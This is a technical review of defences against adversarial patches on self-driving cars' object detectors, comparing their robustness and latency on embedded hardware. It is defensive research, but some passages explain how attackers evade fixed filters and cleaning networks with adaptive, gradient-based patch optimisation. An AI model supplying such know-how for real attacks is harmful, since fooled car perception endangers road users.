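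Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone isn't enough. Their set-up may have made it look somewhat weaker than it is, because the patches were fixed during each round of training and were larger than those in the tests (75 to 90 per cent of the shorter side of a person's bounding box, against 50 per cent). Although the experiments covered only people, they are good evidence against relying solely on training with a small stored collection of patches.

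Each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise on an RTX 4090, so five generations of three patches would take about 53 hours, not counting retraining or testing.

### Retraining and larger networks

A carmaker that updates its detector has to repeat the adversarial training, or at least show that the detector is still robust. At Li and colleagues' rates, four updates a year would take roughly 1,200 to 1,500 GPU-hours per detector, which a carmaker can afford. The delay to each update and the repeated attack tests are probably a greater burden.

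The network may also need to grow, which would add latency and could be a larger burden on the hardware. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of their training patches, average precision against the clothing pattern fell from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent. They guess that this was partly because the detector had limited capacity.

Research on image classifiers provides some evidence that larger networks are harder to attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 comparison of image networks, reports a fitted trend in which attack success falls by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 4 points per doubling. But most of its tests used random or natural changes to the image, so the trend is little evidence of how size affects attacks optimised against the network.

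In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) attacked three networks that steer a car from camera images. The simplest attack succeeded 16 per cent of the time on the largest network, 59 per cent on the middle one and 32 per cent on the smallest, so size alone did not explain the differences. The other four attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on all three.

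Better training can reduce the number of extra parameters a robust model needs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a classifier with 79 million parameters that was about one percentage point more accurate under attack than an earlier record-holder with 267 million. Both used the same training budget. The smaller model still has about eleven times as many parameters as YOLO-small.

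If YOLO-small can't be trained to resist attacks and a team replaces it with a network that takes twice as long to run, each frame takes about 14 milliseconds longer on the Xavier, a runtime ratio of 2.0. The fair comparison is with the undefended YOLO-small that the team would otherwise have used, not an undefended copy of the larger network.

### Pruning

Teams often compress a network before putting it in a car. One method, pruning, removes the weights that contribute least. Removing scattered weights leaves zeros that only some chips can skip. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters, which leaves smaller layers that run faster on ordinary hardware.

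*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why networks that are easy to prune may be easier to attack. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which amplifies changes in some directions more than in others. The amplification factors are the matrix's singular values, $\sigma_i$. A highly compressible layer has most of its amplification in a few directions. If $\sum \sigma_i^2$ is fixed and spread evenly over $k$ directions, each factor is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Going from 100 directions to 4 makes each factor five times as large, so an attacker who finds one of those directions gets five times the effect from the same change to the input.

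Their experiments on image classifiers agreed with this, including after adversarial training. A network trained to be easy to prune started out less robust than an ordinary one but kept more of its accuracy and robustness under heavy pruning. Fine-tuning after pruning reduced robustness much faster than clean accuracy, so a standard accuracy test could miss the damage. Barsbey and colleagues recommend moderate pruning combined with other compression, such as quantisation. The size of the effect on a driving system is uncertain, because other researchers have found that some sparsity improves robustness, and these experiments used small changes across the whole image instead of patches on detectors.

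*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) found that adversarial training made a small digit-recognition network more sensitive to hardware faults that set weights to zero, while pruning made little difference. Results varied a lot between runs, so they are a better reason to test for such faults than to avoid adversarial training.

### 8-bit quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight as a small whole number and a shared scale $s$:

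$$q = \text{round}(w/s), \qquad w \approx s\,q$$

With 8 bits, $q$ can take 256 values and the rounding error is at most $s/2$ for weights within range. The weights take a quarter of the memory they need in 32-bit form. Activations need scales too, which the software usually chooses by running the network on sample images, a step called calibration.

*Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection* (2025) reports that YOLO detectors converted to 8-bit form with TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for compiling networks, ran about 1.5 to 3.3 times faster but lost roughly 3 to 7 per cent of their mean average precision (mAP). Adding noisy and blurred images to the calibration set did not consistently make the detectors more robust to noise and blur. The experiments did not include adversarial patches.

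Rounding the weights does not stop patches from working. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that patches optimised on 32-bit image classifiers remained effective on 8-bit versions of the same networks. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), patches made on one small classifier succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on other architectures, even at 2 bits.

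There is less evidence on whether robustness gained in training survives the rounding. *Recti-Q* (2026) found that 4-bit conversion cut one classifier's accuracy by 4 percentage points on sketches, a kind of image outside its training data, although standard tests had shown no problem. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) prepares networks for compression by simulating pruning and worst-case changes to the weights during training. A network trained with both had 50.1 per cent ordinary accuracy and 31.9 per cent certified accuracy (the share of images classified correctly with a proof of robustness). None of these studies tested an adversarially trained detector against patches before and after 8-bit conversion, the case that matters most here.

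### Retesting the compiled model

A team therefore has to retest robustness after pruning and compilation, as well as after a change of precision. Compilation can change a network's behaviour. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes networks built to behave normally until compilation activates a hidden backdoor. Compilation is unlikely to cause such a large change by accident, but a test on the original model can't rule out differences in the compiled one.

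Compiled models generally don't provide the gradients needed to optimise a patch, so a tester can optimise patches on a version of the network that imitates the compiled model's rounding, then run them on the compiled model. A patch that succeeds shows that the compiled model is vulnerable, but a failure may only mean that the patch didn't transfer, so it is worth trying several patches and adding an attack that needs only the model's outputs.

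### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was an early attempt to make networks robust without adversarial training. It trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first, softened by a "temperature" setting. The second network can be the same size as the first, so the method adds no latency. The second network's outputs change more smoothly as the input changes, which leaves simple gradient attacks with little gradient to use.

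Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that new attacks on image classifiers succeeded against networks trained with defensive distillation as reliably as against ordinary ones. Deng and colleagues adapted distillation to their steering networks and found that it cut the simplest attack's success rate on one of them from about 60 to 10 per cent. It also helped against an attack that optimises each image separately, but not against the other three. Distillation is no longer a credible defence on its own, though it remains useful for making networks smaller.

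### When the likely attacks can be listed in advance

Adversarial training is a good choice when a team can list the objects and kinds of attack that matter. A plausible case is a shuttle on a fixed route whose operator is mainly worried about patches on stop signs. The list can include attacks on a detector's speed as well as its accuracy, since a method called Underload trains detectors against latency attacks.

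To check how far the protection extends, the team can leave one object class and one kind of attack out of training, then optimise new patches against the finished detector for both the listed and the omitted cases. If the omitted attacks succeed about as often as they do on the undefended detector, the training protects only against the listed cases. That may be enough for the shuttle. A car on public roads can meet patches on people and vehicles, printed clothing and projected patterns, and nobody can list them all. Adversarial training is still worth considering there because it leaves the slack free for another defence, which the car will need.

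## Defences that clean the camera image before detection

A team can use any remaining slack to alter each frame before detection so that a patch loses its effect. They can usually add this defence to an existing system without retraining the detector. The defence's running time adds directly to the latency, because detection can't start until the cleaned image is ready.

The time needed to clean an image depends mostly on how the defence looks for the patch. A fixed filter applies the same simple arithmetic to every pixel and can finish in a millisecond or two. Methods that locate and cover the patch often need a second neural network, which takes tens of milliseconds. Generative repair repaints the image with a network that usually has to run many times, which can take seconds.

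### Fixed filters

Local gradient smoothing (LGS) assumes that a patch has sharper, busier texture than the scene around it. It measures how abruptly the brightness changes at each pixel and scales the result to a map $g$ with values from 0 to 1. It sets $g$ to zero in blocks where the changes are mostly small, then darkens what remains:

$$x' = x \odot (1 - \lambda g)$$

where $x$ is the image and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Each step needs only a few operations per pixel, and a GPU can process the pixels in parallel. Wu and colleagues measured a runtime ratio of 1.1, or about 1.4 milliseconds of added time on the Xavier.

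The filter reduces accuracy more than speed. Road scenes contain much busy texture that isn't adversarial, such as foliage, railings and sign lettering. On unattacked images, mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.562 to 0.472, a loss of 16 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for adversarial training on stop signs. The share of real objects that the detector found fell from 51.5 to 43.6 per cent.

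JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It divides the strength $c$ of each pattern by a step size $q$ and rounds the result, so the decoder recovers only

$$\hat{c} = q \cdot \text{round}(c/q)$$

JPEG uses larger step sizes for fine patterns, so faint, fine detail rounds to zero. That can help against an attack that adds faint noise to the whole image. A printed patch has strong contrasts, most of which survive the rounding. In Wu and colleagues' tests, one patch attack on stop signs succeeded 73 per cent of the time without a defence and 75 per cent of the time with JPEG. The defence's ratio of 6.7 corresponds to about 80 milliseconds on the Xavier, and that extra processing gave no protection against this attack.

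Much of that time may be avoidable. After rounding, a JPEG encoder packs the numbers into a compact file, which the decoder then unpacks. This packing loses no information, so it doesn't affect the patch, and it is largely sequential work that suits a CPU. A defence needs only the wave transform, the rounding and the reverse transform, all of which a GPU can do. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) reports that FD-JPEG, a defence based on JPEG, slowed a detector by 25.3 per cent on an RTX 3080 desktop GPU. The detector was Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. Both the hardware and the detector differ from Wu and colleagues', so comparing the two ratios doesn't show how much time a GPU version would save on a Jetson.

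The same paper proposes ASD, a filter that needs less computation. It uses the Haar wavelet, which replaces each 2 × 2 block of pixels with one average and three differences, so it needs only additions, subtractions and scaling. ASD slowed Faster R-CNN by 3.6 per cent and raised average precision by about 23 points against AdvPatch, a patch that hides people from the detector. Combining four levels of the decomposition added another 9 points, but detection then took about 2.5 times as long. The paper suggests that hardware with more parallel units could process the levels in one pass. A car's GPU may have no spare units when it is processing several cameras.

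### How attackers get past a fixed filter

An attacker who knows the filter can design a patch that lacks the feature it looks for. The attacker then minimises

$$L_{\text{hide}}(P) + \mu\, S(P)$$

where $L_{\text{hide}}$ is low when patch $P$ hides the object, $S$ measures the feature that the filter detects, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two. Against LGS, $S$ can be the total difference between neighbouring pixels, which leads to a smooth patch. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, used this approach in a benchmark of patch defences and found LGS relatively easy to bypass.

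Many attackers make smooth patches even when they aren't trying to evade Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS). According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), most current patches come from an optimisation that already rewards smoothness, and the original LGS filter is too weak to remove them. For the paper's benchmark, Zheng and colleagues therefore kept LGS's method of finding busy regions but filled those regions in completely.

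However, smoothing a patch makes it less effective. Without a defence, Wu and colleagues' ordinary patch hid stop signs 73 per cent of the time and their smooth version 38 per cent. With LGS, the figures were 52 and 41 per cent. LGS gave no protection against the smooth patch, but the ordinary patch still hid more signs even with LGS in place.

A stronger attack passes every candidate patch through the filter and then the detector, and adjusts the patch to fool both together. This is straightforward for LGS because most of its operations have usable gradients. Rounding in JPEG has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation while optimising. A fixed filter also behaves the same way every time, so the attacker can develop the patch against an exact copy.

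### Finding and removing the patch

Segment-and-Complete (SAC) labels every pixel as patch or background using a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to recognise large structures and then expands it again. A completion step extends the marked area towards the full shape of a patch, and SAC then blanks out the extended area.

Labelling every pixel takes a lot of computation because part of the network must run at full resolution. A layer with only 16 channels at 640 × 640 pixels produces 26 MB of 32-bit numbers, twice as much as a 32-channel layer at 320 × 320. Wu and colleagues measured a runtime ratio of 5.6 for SAC, which means it adds about 65 milliseconds on the Xavier, for a total of 79. This fits a 100-millisecond deadline for perception alone, with 21 milliseconds left for everything else, but is far too slow for a 33-millisecond deadline. In a pipeline like Gu and colleagues',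 with 8.6 milliseconds of slack on a Jetson AGX Orin, LGS would probably fit, but SAC would have to run nearly eight times as fast as on the Xavier.

SAC has almost no effect on detection accuracy in unattacked images. Wu and colleagues measured an mAP of 0.558 with SAC and 0.562 without it. But SAC can miss a real patch, and each of their four stop-sign attacks succeeded exactly as often with it as without it. They attribute such failures to SAC's design, which mainly targets square patches with fine, noisy texture.

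Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, where the pixel values are unusually varied. For a small window in which value $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the pixels, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, turns the high-entropy spots into a complete patch outline. Jedi then fills the outlined area from the edge inwards with a weighted average of nearby pixels. To measure entropy, Jedi counts pixel values in many overlapping windows, which takes much more computation than LGS's subtractions. Wu and colleagues did not time Jedi because only a MATLAB version was available, which would have made the comparison unfair.

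NutNet uses an autoencoder trained to reconstruct ordinary image content well and anything else badly. It splits each frame into small blocks, passes them through the autoencoder and greys out those that come back badly distorted. It can therefore remove new kinds of adversarial patch, but it may also remove unusual parts of an ordinary scene.

### PatchBlock

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for embedded computers that uses no second neural network and runs entirely on the CPU, to leave the GPU free for detection. The defence has three stages, called chunking, separating and mitigating.

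Chunking slides a window across the image to cut it into overlapping squares. The recommended window is 50 pixels wide. Smaller windows locate a patch more precisely but produce more chunks to process.

For each chunk, PatchBlock then calculates the mutual information with its neighbours, which measures how much the pixel values in one area reveal about those in another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

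where $p(x,y)$ is how often the values $x$ and $y$ occur together, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are how often each occurs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that chunks overlapping a patch have unusually high values. An earlier version compared each chunk with the whole image. Using only the neighbours cut this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds per image on a laptop. PatchBlock as a whole takes about 73 milliseconds on the same laptop for a 224 × 224 image, so if both measurements used that size, mutual information still accounts for about four-fifths of the time.

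The separating stage uses an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the chunks into two groups. An unusual chunk ends up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. Each tree works on a 30 per cent sample of the chunks. An ordinary isolation forest chooses its splits at random, but PatchBlock selects splits that separate the values clearly, so it needs fewer of them. It sends roughly the most unusual 1 per cent of chunks to the last stage.

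Mitigating applies singular value decomposition, which writes a chunk $m$ as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength, and keeps only the strongest $r$:

$$\hat{m} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^T$$

Each $u_i v_i^T$ is a pattern of rows and columns, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. PatchBlock keeps enough patterns to retain 85 to 90 per cent of the chunk's information. This weakens a patch without blanking out that part of the scene.

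PatchBlock always alters a fixed share of the chunks, so its running time should vary little between attacked and unattacked frames, which makes it easier to schedule. It therefore also alters images with no patch in them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean images as minimal, but the clean figures in their tables appear to be for the undefended network.

An attack cut the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 from 79.6 to 3 per cent on a Jetson Orin, and PatchBlock restored it to 68 per cent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured each classification result on a random sample of 1,000 images. In person detection on one dataset, the score rose from 14.28 per cent under attack to 92.86 per cent with PatchBlock. Those percentages match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the detection test may have been very small.

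The paper assumes that the attacker knows the defence but reports no test with an adaptive attack. An attacker could try to lower the patch's mutual information with its surroundings. The fixed 1 per cent quota may be another weakness, because a second, even stranger pattern placed nearby might use it up and leave the real patch untouched.

### Throughput and latency with PatchBlock

PatchBlock takes several times as long as the networks it protects, even on small images:

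| Device | PatchBlock, 224 × 224 | ResNet-50, 224 × 224 | Total per frame | PatchBlock, 416 × 416 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 74 ms | 18 ms | 92 ms | 326 ms |
| Jetson Orin | 204 ms | 61 ms | 265 ms | 782 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 318 ms | 72 ms | 390 ms | 1,384 ms |

On the Jetson Orin, the runtime ratio is 4.3, but adding the same 204 milliseconds to a faster network that takes 14 milliseconds would give a ratio of almost 16. The Orin takes four times as long to run ResNet-50 here as the older Xavier takes to run YOLO-small on a larger image, which suggests that the classifier wasn't well optimised for the Orin.

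Chattopadhyay and colleagues reduce idle time by having the CPU clean new frames while the GPU processes earlier ones. The Orin completes 3.8 frames per second when the two take turns and 4.9 when they overlap, a rate limited by the slower CPU step. Each frame still needs 204 milliseconds on the CPU and then 61 on the GPU, so its latency remains 265 milliseconds.

PatchBlock also cleans frames in batches of two to four, which can raise throughput further but makes frames wait for each other. Suppose a camera delivers 15 frames per second and the CPU can clean four frames in the time it takes to clean one. This assumption is generous, because PatchBlock already spreads the work on a single image across the CPU's cores. The first frame in a batch of four waits 200 milliseconds for the other three, then spends 204 on the CPU and 61 on the GPU. The last frame doesn't wait for the batch to fill,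 but it waits for the GPU to process the other three. Every frame takes 450 to 465 milliseconds. The system still handles 15 frames per second, close to the undefended maximum of 16, but each result takes more than seven times as long as it would without the defence.

PatchBlock is too slow for driving, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the detection times feasible for real-time applications, which may be true of some surveillance systems. Cleaning a frame takes 782 milliseconds on the Orin, nearly eight times a 100-millisecond deadline, and detection begins only after that. A car at 40 km/h travels 8.7 metres in that time. In the braking example with a stop sign 20 metres away, the car had to start braking within 0.69 seconds, so it would have passed that point while PatchBlock was still cleaning the first frame. The laptop also takes more than three times as long as the deadline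 allows.

PatchBlock takes longer on larger images. Going from 224 to 416 pixels a side gives 3.4 times as many pixels, and PatchBlock took 3.8 to 4.5 times as long. If the time grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, a 640 × 640 frame would take about 1.9 seconds on the Orin. A larger window or a longer step between windows would reduce this time, but the defence would need retesting with those settings.

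PatchBlock seems to be faster than similar defences. Its paper reports 0.317 seconds per image, compared with 0.431 for ODDR, an earlier method from the same group, and 1.133 for Jedi. The paper doesn't name the device used for this comparison, but 0.317 matches PatchBlock's results on the Orin Nano and is over four times its time on the laptop. The accompanying energy figures, 15.83 joules per batch for PatchBlock, 20.57 for ODDR and 48.87 for Jedi, come from the laptop's power sensors. They support the ranking but are unsuitable for budgeting energy on a Jetson. An Orin Nano module at its 25-watt limit would use at most 7.9 joules in 0.317 seconds.

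### Nine defences against the same patches

In most papers, researchers test their own defence against attacks they chose, so the results are hard to compare between papers. Zheng and colleagues tested nine of these defences on 11 detectors, with 94 kinds of patch and images of 416 × 416 pixels. The table gives average precision for detecting people, in per cent, across the detectors. The figures for unattacked images come from the paper's supplement.

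| Defence | Unattacked images | Attacked images, mean | Attacked images, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | not given |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Adyolo | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| LGS, with filling | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Zmask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

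Adyolo and NAPGuard find adversarial patches with an object detector. PAD uses Segment Anything, a large general-purpose segmentation network. Zmask detects abnormally strong signals inside the network under attack, and DIFFender uses a generative model.

SAC was the fastest at about 44 milliseconds per image, followed by Adyolo at 62 and NutNet at 71. Zmask took about 0.4 seconds and PAD about 30 seconds, which rules PAD out for a car despite its good results. These times are more useful for ranking the defences than for deciding how much processing time to allow, because the benchmark wasn't designed around embedded hardware.

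Even the ranking by speed depends on the implementation. LGS was slower than SAC here, although Wu and colleagues found that LGS added the time of 0.1 detector runs and SAC added 4.6. The arithmetic in LGS is far too simple to take longer than SAC's U-Net on the same processor, so LGS probably ran as a slow CPU implementation. Anyone considering a newer method, such as AntiStyler (CVPR 2026), would need to know which device and image size were used for its timing, and whether the whole defence ran on the GPU.

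NutNet had the best mean and the best worst case, and it was nearly as fast as Adyolo. But it lowered the average precision of YOLOv7, the detector that best withstood the patches without cleaning, from 65.1 to 63.7 per cent. DIFFender lowered it to 56.5 per cent. Cleaning can do more harm than good on a detector that is already fairly robust. A team that has used adversarial training therefore needs to test the trained detector with and without cleaning, because the gains from training and cleaning may not be additive.

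Zheng and colleagues also compared how accurately each defence located the patches. NAPGuard was clearly the most accurate. NutNet was only average, yet attacks had the lowest success rate against it. Against AdvPatch, the areas marked by SAC and NutNet both scored about 21 per cent for overlap with the true patches, but average precision was 52 per cent with SAC and 72 per cent with NutNet. One reason may be that covering part of a patch is often enough to break it. Marking some background by mistake lowers the overlap score but may do little harm, unless the marked area contains the object itself. How well a defence finds patches is therefore a poor guide to how well the detector will work.

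Zheng and colleagues tested defences on 540 photographs of printed patches, taken at distances of up to 9 metres, in different light and from different angles. PAD performed worse than many of the other defences because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. LGS and NAPGuard did well. The photographs were taken with a phone camera, so a test with the car's own camera is still necessary.

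Patches that look like ordinary pictures were harder to remove. One attack, GNAP, uses a picture of a dog. It hid people less often than most patches did, leaving the undefended detector with an average precision of 73.5 per cent. SAC did not change that figure, and NutNet raised it only to 80.5 per cent.

Better training data greatly improved some defences. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection of patches, and its average precision against AdvCloak, a clothing-style pattern not in that collection, rose from 4 to 71 per cent. Adyolo improved only from 18 to 22 per cent. Like adversarial training, this retraining adds no running time in the car.

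Some patches make a detector report a person who isn't there, which could cause a car to brake for no reason. NutNet and PAD removed all of these false detections in the supplement's tests. SAC failed to remove most of them on some detectors, and Adyolo sometimes made them worse.

The adaptive attacks in the benchmark were generally more effective against the fast defences. Attackers can calculate gradients through SAC's U-Net and optimise a patch that it fails to mark. NutNet was also easier to bypass than DIFFender, whose random steps make the optimisation harder. PAD held up best, partly because Zheng and colleagues could not calculate gradients through it and instead attacked it more indirectly, by making the patch resemble its surroundings. A better attack might still defeat PAD, because difficulty in calculating gradients is weak evidence of robustness, as defensive distillation showed.

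The resistance of Jedi and Zmask is more reassuring, because a patch needs varied pixels or strong internal signals to work, and suppressing these to avoid detection also weakens the attack. However, neither defence did well against ordinary patches, and both are slow.

### Repairing the image with a diffusion model

Once a defence has found a patch, it has to fill the area with something else. Zheng and colleagues compared filling it with black, filling it with grey and repainting it. Black worked better than grey, repainting gave mixed results, and overall the choice made little difference. A detector can usually recognise a person with a black square on their chest, so there is little reason to spend time repainting the area.

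This counts against the most expensive defences. Diffusion purification adds random noise to the image to drown out the adversarial pattern:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and a smaller $\bar{\alpha}_t$ means more of it. A diffusion model, trained to remove noise from ordinary images, then restores the picture in many small steps. Each step runs the whole model, so the time is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the time for one run. If one run took as long as YOLO-small on the Xavier, 20 steps would take about 280 milliseconds. Diffusion models are usually much larger than that.

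The noise needed to hide a faint attack is easy to remove afterwards, but enough noise to erase a printed patch would also erase distant signs and pedestrians. DIFFender deals with this by using a text-guided diffusion model to locate the patch and then repaint only that area. It still took more than a second per image in the benchmark, and it had the lowest mean score of the nine defences on both attacked and unattacked images. Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of DIFFender because the published code was incomplete, so the original may do somewhat better.

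LightPure is a purification method built for the Jetson Nano, an even smaller computer than the ones in these tests. A fast result there would be encouraging, but image size matters as much as hardware. A 640 × 640 frame has about eight times as many pixels as the 224 × 224 images common in classification tests, and a car has several cameras. For such a method to be useful in driving, someone would have to show that it protects a detector from printed patches at the camera's full working resolution, within a few tens of milliseconds.

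## Defences that run the detector many times

Repeated-inference defences run the detector several times on each frame and vary the image or the network between runs, so a patch has to work in most of the runs.

The running time is roughly

$$T \approx T_0 + N\,c\,t$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $t$ is the time for one ordinary run, $c$ is the cost of a run inside the defence relative to an ordinary one, and $T_0$ is the time spent combining the results. With $c = 1$ and YOLO-small's 14 milliseconds on the Xavier, two runs take 28 milliseconds and seven take 98. A 33-millisecond deadline therefore has room for two runs in total, and a 100-millisecond deadline for seven, before the tracker or planner has done anything.

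### When batching helps

Batching, or giving the GPU several images in one call, can lower $c$. The GPU reads each layer's weights once for the whole batch, the CPU launches the work once, and the batch uses parts of the GPU that one image would leave idle.

Sharing the weights across a batch saves a detector little time. Reading YOLO-small's 29 MB of weights takes about 0.2 milliseconds at the bandwidth measured on a Jetson AGX Orin. The activations differ for every image, and one early layer can produce 13 MB of them. Batching therefore helps mainly when a single image is too small to keep the GPU busy, as with the ResNet-18 processes that could not fill a quarter of the AGX Orin's GPU. A detector working on 640 × 640 pixels probably fills a small GPU already, in which case a batch of ten will take nearly ten times as long as one image.

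Batching copies of one frame avoids the waiting that made PatchBlock's batches slow, because all the copies are available as soon as the frame arrives.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. For a classifier $f$, the smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x + \epsilon) = c\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

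where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. A small change to the image barely changes the range of noisy copies, so it can shift only a few votes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) turns this into a guarantee. If the top class has a probability of at least $p_A > 1/2$ under the noise, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences.

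Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a real network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Classify a few noisy copies to find the likely top class.
2. Classify $n$ new noisy copies and count how many fall in that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with probability $1 - \alpha$.
4. Return the class and the radius if the bound is above one half, and otherwise abstain.

The best possible outcome is that all $n$ copies agree. If the true probability were $p$, that would happen with probability $p^n$. The lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to $\alpha$, which is $\alpha^{1/n}$. With $\alpha = 0.001$:

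| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius | Time at 14 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ | 0.14 s |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 1.4 s |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ | 14 s |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 23 min |

Only seven copies fit within a 100-millisecond deadline, and they give no certificate because the bound is 0.37, below the required 0.5. Ten copies miss the deadline and still give almost no certificate. A radius of 1σ needs at least 40 copies, which take 0.56 seconds. These figures assume that every copy gives the same result. If one copy in a hundred differs, the radius falls from 1.50σ to 1.35σ, and if one differs in a run of only ten, the procedure must abstain.

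Researchers usually take far more samples than a car could. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) gives about 100,000 for a radius of 4σ at 99.9 per cent confidence, close to the 3.81σ in the table. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) also gives 100,000 as the usual number, and proposes tests that use as few samples as possible to decide whether an image is robust at a chosen radius. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) analyses how much the radius shrinks when fewer samples are used. In the unanimous case, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 keeps about 65 per cent of the radius, which is worthwhile in a data centre but still takes 14 seconds per frame in a car.

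A team could instead calculate certificates offline on test images and have the car run only enough copies to find the majority answer. Ten unanimous copies are just enough to show that a class has more than half the probability. But running ten copies takes 140 milliseconds, and the offline certificates give only the share of test images that were robust, with no guarantee for the frame the car is processing.

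Smoothing also offers no useful guarantee against printed patches at any speed a car's computer could manage. Suppose a patch of 64 × 64 pixels changes each of its 12,288 colour values by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The size of that change is about 55. Even if the detector gave the same result on all 100,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be about 15 to certify it, and noise that strong would destroy the image. The guarantee suits faint changes spread over the whole frame, which generally require access to the digital image.

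### Covering the patch with PatchCleanser

A patch drastically changes a small area, so a mask that covers that area removes the attack completely. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) solve this for image classifiers by trying masks all over the image, and prove that their way of choosing between the resulting predictions is safe.

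The masks have to overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. For a patch $p$ pixels wide and masks placed $s$ pixels apart, each mask must be at least

$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide. On a 224 × 224 image with a 32-pixel patch, a 6 × 6 grid of masks needs a spacing of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide, each covering 8 per cent of the image. A 2 × 2 grid needs only four runs, but its masks are 128 pixels wide and cover a third of the image. The classifier is then more likely to lose sight of the object.

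PatchCleanser first classifies 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask applied. If all the answers are the same, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose answer differs from the majority and classifies it again with every mask in turn added as a second mask. If all of a copy's new answers match its original one, PatchCleanser returns that answer. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

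The proof requires the classifier to be right on the unattacked image under every pair of masks. One first-round mask must cover the patch, so the classifier gets that copy right and the first-round answers can't all be the same wrong answer. If the correct answer is in the minority, the copy with the patch covered passes the second round, because the patch stays covered under every second mask. A copy with a wrong answer can't pass, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. The result is therefore correct whatever the patch looks like, even if the attacker knows the whole defence.

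An unattacked frame usually needs 36 runs, or 504 milliseconds at 14 milliseconds each. In the example above, normally just one mask covers the patch completely. If the detector gives the same wrong answer for all the other copies, an attacked frame needs at least 72 runs, which take about a second. In the worst case, where the detector gives a different answer for almost every copy, the total is 1,296 runs and 18 seconds. An attacker who can't change the final answer may still slow detection. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant whose worst case grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but it is less accurate on unattacked images.

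They compared several certified defences on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, against a square patch covering 2 per cent of the image:

| Defence | Time per image | Accuracy, unattacked | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagCert | 14.0 ms | 45.3% | 22.7% |
| PatchGuard | 44.2 ms | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser, fastest setting | 78.8 ms | 82.7% | 44.3% |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 672.4 ms | 83.8% | 62.2% |

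The tests used between 4 and 36 masks. If the fastest setting used four, each mask took 19.7 milliseconds at that setting and 18.7 milliseconds with 36, so the total time grew almost in proportion to the number of masks.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack for images like those in the test. The car can't check the proof for a new frame, because it doesn't know the right answer. The proof depends on the defender's estimate of the patch size. Overestimating the size reduces certified accuracy, while underestimating it can invalidate the guarantee. Defending against several patches requires combinations of masks, which multiplies the number of runs. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 45.8 per cent against two patches covering 1 per cent of the image each, compared with 63.2 per cent against one patch covering 2 per cent.

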